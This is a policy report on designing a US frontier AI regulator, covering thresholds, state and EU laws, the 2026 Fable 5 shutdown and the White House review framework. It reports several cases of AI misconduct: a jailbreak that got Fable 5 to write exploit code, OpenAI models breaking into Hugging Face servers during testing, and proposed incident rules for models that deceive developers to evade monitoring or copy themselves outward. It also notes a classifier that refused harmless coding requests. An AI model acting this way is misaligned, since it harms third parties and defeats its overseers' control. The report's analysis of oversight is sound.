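# Designing an Independent Regulator for Frontier AI: Mandate, Assessment, Appeals and Public Records

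## What a regulatory agency does and whom it has to convince

A frontier AI regulator is a public agency with legal power over the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union has had one with full enforcement powers since August 2026, and a few US states are setting up small offices. The US federal government has none, though several competing designs have been proposed. Any such agency needs a statute that gives it a mandate, which consists of its tasks, its powers and the legal test for its decisions.

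### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use proxies. California's definition covers any broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The state will review this definition every year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same figure. In both states, the heavier duties apply only to developers (the companies that train these models) with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

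Few companies qualify. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and European rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. It tracked around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Three is probably an undercount, because developers often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Still, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to compete at this level. This affects how an agency should be designed, because a regulator that oversees half a dozen companies can get to know each one well but also depends on them for most of its information.

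A compute threshold can miss dangerous models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as larger ones. The EU sets its threshold lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and lets its AI Office designate models below that threshold.

### Rules, licenses, inspections and penalties

Regulatory agencies do four things, though not every agency does all of them. They make rules, which fill in what a statute leaves open. New York's act, for example, lets a new state office add reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. They license companies or approve products. The strictest version is approval regulation, under which nobody may sell or use a product until the regulator has judged the evidence and given approval. They inspect, which can mean demanding documents, visiting a site or testing the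 product. And they enforce, with fines or orders to stop.

Registration is much weaker than licensing because the company only has to tell the state what it is doing. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration should come first, because governments cannot regulate what they cannot see. In the United States, companies register medical devices and securities with the federal government, but Hadfield found no equivalent for AI models. New York opened a register in the autumn of 2026. It asks who owns a developer and whom to contact there, whereas Hadfield wants information on training data, model size, safety tests and known risks.

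A regulatory agency is easy to confuse with a standards body, a testing institute or a court. A standards body writes specifications but cannot force anyone to follow them. A testing institute takes measurements. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot block a release if the results are bad. A court can compel, but it rules only on the case somebody brings, usually after the damage is done, whereas an agency can look for problems before anyone has sued.

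### Three existing regulators

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC licenses civilian reactors, stations inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. In the mid-2020s it had nearly 3,000 staff and oversaw about ninety operating power reactors. Up to five commissioners lead it. Its statute gives them removal protection, so the president may dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns this kind of rule.

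The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew out of a 1906 law against adulterated food and medicine. It gained the power to hold back new drugs in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about a hundred people. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to prove that a drug is safe and that it works. The FDA also oversees medical devices, most food and tobacco. It is far larger than the NRC, with roughly 19,000 employees before the 2025 layoffs.

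The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) was formed in 2007, when the securities dealers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA licenses brokers, examines their firms and can fine or expel them. Its staff of about 4,000 oversees some 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an AI body on this model in July 2026.

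### Two audiences

An AI agency would have to convince developers that it will treat them fairly and the public that it won't favor the industry, though each group expects otherwise. Developers have the models and the internal test results, and they employ many of the people who can interpret them, so a developer that expects bad treatment can disclose only the legal minimum, fight every order in court or lobby for a weaker statute. If people think the industry controls the agency, they will have little reason to believe the agency's assurances that a model is safe.

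Developers fear that a regulator will make arbitrary decisions, take too long or leak their trade secrets. There is no agreed way to measure a model's dangers, so two officials could interpret the same test result differently. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), an early comparison of possible agency structures, warned that several layers of review could make the process cumbersome. It also warned that an expert on temporary loan to the government might see one company's trade secrets and then go back to work for a competitor. Companies that foresee this may not submit their systems.

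The public fears regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and secrecy, which makes capture hard to detect. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they do not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted the country to establish safety guardrails. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters favored new regulations and most thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. This is awkward for anyone designing an agency, because a president and a Senate will choose its leaders. General support for guardrails also does not guarantee support for any particular regulator.

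The suspicion crosses party lines. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, argues that both parties in Congress have long caved to the technology industry. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, complained that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them. The history of California's SB 53 offers some support for this view. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the attorney general's power to issue regulations. Whether these changes were capture or ordinary compromise depends on how necessary one thinks the audits were.

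### Remedies that pull against each other

Several of the obvious safeguards reassure one audience but worry the other.

Contact with industry is the clearest case. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo, a permanent civil service staff would reduce conflicts of interest but could lose touch with what companies were building. Experts rotating in from the private sector would bring current knowledge but reintroduce those conflicts. Without close contact, the agency risks making the ignorant decisions that developers fear, but with it the agency will look captured by industry.

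Confidentiality can also reassure companies without informing the public. Hadfield's proposed registry would be open only to the government, as tax records are, so that companies could disclose commercial details without revealing them to rivals. The California Legislature's *SB 53* already exempts reports of serious safety incidents from the state's public records law, and New York does the same. From 2028, the New York office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Developers can easily accept such a report, but citizens can't learn from it which company had an incident or what the office did about it.

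The quickest way to settle a concern is also for officials and company engineers to talk it through. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the EU AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. Christoph (2026) warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that if such talks end in vague, non-binding assurances, companies will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a quick settlement was sound or too lenient.

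This is why three other features come up so often in proposals. Each offers something to both sides.

- Independent assessment is testing or auditing by people whom the developer does not control. The public gets evidence that the company did not write itself, and the developer gets a specific finding it can check and dispute, which is better than an official's hunch. In the closest version an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access near that of an employee.
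- Appeal protects a developer against a bad decision. In a merits review the reviewer may decide the question afresh; in judicial review a court checks only whether the agency acted within its powers, followed its procedure and gave adequate reasons. A stay suspends the decision in the meantime. The public benefits too, because an agency that expects a challenge has to build a case that would survive one, and because citizens' groups can use the same route if the law lets them.
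- Published reasons let companies predict the next decision and let everyone else see whether the agency followed its evidence. The fullest form is a decision record, a public file of what the agency decided, on what evidence, for what reasons and over whose dissent.

The argument is plausible, but assessment, appeals and public records can each go wrong. An assessor who depends on the developer's fees is hardly independent, a long stay pending appeal can keep a dangerous model on sale, and heavy redaction can remove everything useful from a decision record.

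### How AI differs from reactors and drugs

Most of the experience that designers of an AI agency can borrow comes from regulating nuclear reactors and drugs, and it fits AI imperfectly in at least four ways.

The first is pace. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is ten months. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit a model up to thirty days before release. Models also keep changing after release, while an approved drug stays the same. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, therefore want a new body to certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model at one point in time.

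The deeper difficulty is measurement, because there is no settled science of frontier assessment, as Nguyen and colleagues put it. Models reach the maximum scores on benchmarks, and published results often include no estimate of their uncertainty. Nobody can yet trace a failure in a large AI model to its source, as engineers can trace an autopilot's failure to code that a person wrote. Hadfield gives the example of a model that researchers had trained further on insecure computer code, and which then also advised users to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. Outsiders can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but the most advanced models stay on their developers' servers. An agency that had to find a model "safe" in the FDA's sense would be making a claim that the evidence may not support.

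Harm can also occur before a model is sold. An unreleased drug harms few people, but a developer may use a powerful model internally for months, during which thieves could steal it or it could evade the developer's control. New York's act therefore requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A regulator that could only approve or block sales would act too late to prevent such harm. Nuclear regulation is the better guide here, because the NRC must give permission before construction and operation begin. None of the US state laws requires permission to begin training a model.

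Test results can also be dangerous in themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Publishing the details of such a finding would help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security asset, and that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. They suggest sorting results from the outset into public ratings, findings confidential to the company and classified details. The NRC has long kept plant security plans secret, but an AI regulator may have to keep secret the decisive evidence for its decision.

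### Who had legal power in December 2026

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers in Europe and the United States. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk and, at the extreme, have a model withdrawn from the market. But Christoph described its unit for the most advanced models as small and cited a recommendation to raise supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

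The three US state laws rely on disclosure, and none makes a developer wait for approval. In California, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York has gone furthest in building an institution, with an office inside the Department of Financial Services whose running costs large developers share. That office was still tiny in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general added a separate enforcement unit in November. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level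 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reports in Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*).

| Law | Applies from | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Christoph |
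| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Future of Privacy Forum |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general; the new office for registration failures | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York State Assembly |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Latham & Watkins |

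There was nothing at the federal level to put in such a table. CAISI tested models by agreement, and a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access, alongside several informal reviews. House members from both parties were forming a caucus on AI safety ahead of the new Congress in January 2027.

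## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026 without a regulator

From June 2026, federal officials influenced when two leading developers could release their newest models, and to whom. They relied on an executive order, an export control law and private negotiation.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump canceled a May 21 signing of an order on frontier AI because he disliked the text. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess each new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, cut this to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

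The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

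The order imposed duties only on agencies. Developers did not have to submit a model, wait for an answer or act on the results, and the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The benchmark measured only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model within the order's scope.

The 30 days run before a model goes to trusted partners, not before general sale, and the order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last.

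### Export controls on Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It did so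 within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit watchdog.

Lutnick did not say what the danger was. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

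The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested on the exploit task, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders had no government analysis to compare it with. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on June 16.

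### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a regulation, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

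Neither was an easy fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem was that a person who types a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none.

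Commerce would probably answer that access could pass on some of a model's technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

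On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

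### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation with the White House and the department. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

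During those weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to see why the original safeguards had justified a worldwide shutdown.

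Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, assign technical staff to work with the testers, contribute computing power and share its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic did not say whether any of it was a condition for getting the models back. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute gives Commerce the task of approving AI models for release.

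OpenAI's case left even less documentation. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company said it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. Sobhan (2026) identified the model as GPT-5.6 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

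Protect Democracy alleged "on information and belief", meaning without having the document, that OpenAI had negotiated a private agreement with the government. The restricted release lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant. De Mooy noted that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. Anthropic, by contrast, had a letter that a lawyer could read and dispute.

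### A finished framework that officials would not publish

In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. The press release did not name any participating companies. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the review framework was complete. The official would not describe its contents, saying that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

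Outsiders could infer from the June order that the framework covered models above the NSA's cyber threshold, but they could not tell which models those were because the threshold is classified.

Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, named Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the companies that reviewed the framework with the White House on August 3 and 4. This is a personal blog, so its list should be treated with some caution. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, likewise reported that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that have seen the rules can plan their testing and release dates around requirements that smaller rivals have to guess.

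Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Protect Democracy called it a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The order says the opposite, and De Mooy accepts that the government had no statutory authority to make companies hand over models. The critics' case rests on what happened in June. Commerce had just shown that it could take a model off the market within hours, so a developer that received a polite request would have to consider the consequences of refusing. De Mooy thought the companies had probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI agreed to the request it received, so nobody knows how the government would have responded to a refusal. Calling the scheme licensing may go too far, since developers had no formal duty to apply, but calling it voluntary ignores the threat behind the requests.

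### The lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to seek records on the framework from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export bureau. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

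It also asked the agencies to handle the request quickly. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. The science office asked the group to send the request another way, and the other two did not respond within the statutory ten days. On September 1 the group sued in federal court in Washington, seeking the records by September 30. It argued that new models came out every few weeks, so records released on an ordinary timetable would be out of date before anyone could use them.

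The government responded to the suit quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Conner described the framework as still unpublished on October 13, more than two months after officials had finished it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

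On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short agreement at the White House. The agreement's title uses "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks of any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

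- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them

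This covers a much broader range of subjects than the June order, which dealt only with cyber capabilities in the weeks before release. The line about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The external auditor resembles the one Illinois law will require from 2028.

But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would break its commitment but not the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026),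 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The government's case and the complaints

The administration never set out its case in one place, but its documents and officials' remarks contain three arguments.

The first is speed. In the order's opening, the administration refuses to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, and a 30-day voluntary review takes a developer less time than a licensing system probably would. Informal power also lets officials act quickly when they see a danger. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out, whereas a new rule would normally take months.

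Officials also argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, TechRadar reported. They saw no need for a new statute because, in their view, export control law already allowed the Fable 5 letter and they could rely on cooperation for the rest.

The argument for secrecy has some merit. Mayer Brown, though skeptical of the legal theory, accepted that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, and De Mooy called security review before release reasonable in principle. But the argument justifies withholding much less than the government did. De Mooy pointed out that the government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that trigger export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI framework could do the same.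 Publishing time limits or a list of possible outcomes seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected to the standard used for the recall. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. De Mooy observed that customers, including universities, health systems and banks, now had to plan for losing a critical supplier overnight because of a government decision.

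Public-interest groups cared more about accountability. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy argued that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that the public cannot rule out favoritism in the choice of trusted partners.

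It also cited an example of openness from outside government. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluation groups, published their own analysis the same day. Readers of these reports could not learn whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure.

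### Four questions without a public answer

- **What test applied?** The June 12 letter did not set one out. The House members asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard and what would lead it to lift the controls. Under the framework, a developer outside the White House meetings could not predict whether its next model would be covered.
- **Who decided?** Lutnick signed both letters, but the House members still had to ask who could restore access. Under the order the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside body to catch mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. Roughly 100 organizations had early access to models by August, according to De Mooy, and no published criteria explained why those 100. By November officials had also asked staff at the government's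 testing center to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).
- **On what evidence?** Anthropic had to reconstruct the case against Fable 5 from conversations and a report by another company. Citizens had less to go on. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, De Mooy wrote.
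- **Where could anyone object?** The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and no published document named an official or panel that would hear a developer's appeal. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the export controls on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted them. OpenAI's customers did not have even a published order to challenge.

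## The mandate: what the agency decides and by what test

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, he did not name a test that the model had failed. Congress would have to set the test in statute and decide which companies the agency oversees, when in a model's life a review begins, what officials can order, and what happens if they miss their deadline.

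### Which developers the law covers

Most proposals pick out companies by compute and money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, starts at 10²⁶ operations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

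- Every developer of a frontier model publishes a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also hire a licensed private body to assess whether their precautions are good enough.

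The difference between "and" and "or" affects how some companies are regulated. A startup that had spent $5 billion on training but had hardly any customers would fall under Anthropic's framework but stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, however capable its model was.

Someone also has to keep the thresholds current. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out this limit. The sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller companies that the agency would not expand to cover them. Yet as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models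 each year. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency, among other factors, but an official who concluded from it that the threshold was too high could not lower it.

Senator Mark Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead defines a frontier model by what it can do. It covers any model or combination of models that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a small model built to design pathogens, which a compute threshold would miss. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has tested the model, and the modification clause might cover a great many models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

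A combination would probably work best. Compute is easy to measure, and a compute threshold lets companies know in advance which models are presumed to be covered. The agency can then add or exempt particular models if it publishes its reasons. The EU's law already works partly this way.

### When a review begins

Release is the easiest moment to regulate because it is public. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to evaluate the most capable models before they go on sale. A statute would also specify when a later version needs a new evaluation. Without such a rule, developers that update their models every few weeks would either be under constant review or escape review after the first version.

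OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during internal testing, so a review at release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's blueprint would address this partly through periodic assessments by outside bodies that CAISI has certified. These would cover internal use, the security of model weights and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The FRONTIER Act would require developers' safety frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development or internal use in an emergency. But the bill has no scheduled government review at either stage.

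*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that regulation start earlier. Its five principles for legislation would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also slow frontier development as a whole and keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a rule, the agency would have to review how companies use unreleased models.

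Training is the hardest stage to review because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's original procedure, a utility first obtained a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then an operating license based on the finished plant. An AI agency could likewise judge a developer's security and monitoring plans before training and the model's test results afterward. The comparison is imperfect because reactor designers can calculate in advance how much heat a core will produce, whereas AI developers have often been surprised by what a model could do.

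### What officials can order

An agency needs several powers to respond in proportion to the problem, starting with the power to obtain information. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report critical safety incidents, including stolen model weights, loss of control, and cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Once the agency learns of an incident, it can order a specific repair, which costs the company less than a ban.

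Fines work only if they are large enough to matter to the company. The bill's ordinary maximum is $1 million per violation per day. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a single violation that lasted all year would cost about 0.7 percent of that revenue. Anthropic wants penalties that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The FRONTIER Act has a higher limit of $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, and willful violations would be crimes.

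The emergency order is the bill's strongest power, and it differs clearly from Lutnick's June letter. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would have to name the model, describe the conduct or circumstances that create the risk, state the conditions for lifting the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access. In June, an order to switch off one capability of Fable 5 might have protected the public with much less disruption than the worldwide shutdown.

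These requirements are weaker for provisional orders. The Secretary could issue one on a preliminary determination, before a technical assessment is complete, and without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. Some such power is hard to avoid, because officials could not wait a month for a report if a model were copying itself to outside servers.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not send another letter like the June one citing that risk. But they could still argue that a restriction had another purpose, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. If the letter were as unexplained as Lutnick's, a court might have trouble deciding whether the exclusive procedure applied.

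### "Adequate protection" and "substantial evidence"

Nuclear and drug law contain the two best-known tests that Congress could borrow. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the NRC to license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate. It may consider cost when it requires protection beyond that level.

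The NRC put numbers on this idea in 1986. One of its safety goals is that a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a plant accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets such a goal because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They combine these rates to calculate how often a chain of failures would damage the core.

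An "adequate protection" standard would let an AI agency demand stronger safeguards as models improved, without asking Congress for a new law. The agency could also consider every kind of danger, including ones that legislators had not foreseen. However, nobody has failure rates for the ways a frontier model might escape control or help a terrorist. Without them, "adequate" could come to mean whatever current officials find tolerable, and developers would be right to call this arbitrary.

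Drug law is more specific about evidence. A manufacturer must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, and the statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA long interpreted this standard as requiring at least two convincing trials, but since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Safety is a separate requirement, and the FDA judges it by weighing the drug's risks against its benefits for the patients who would take it.

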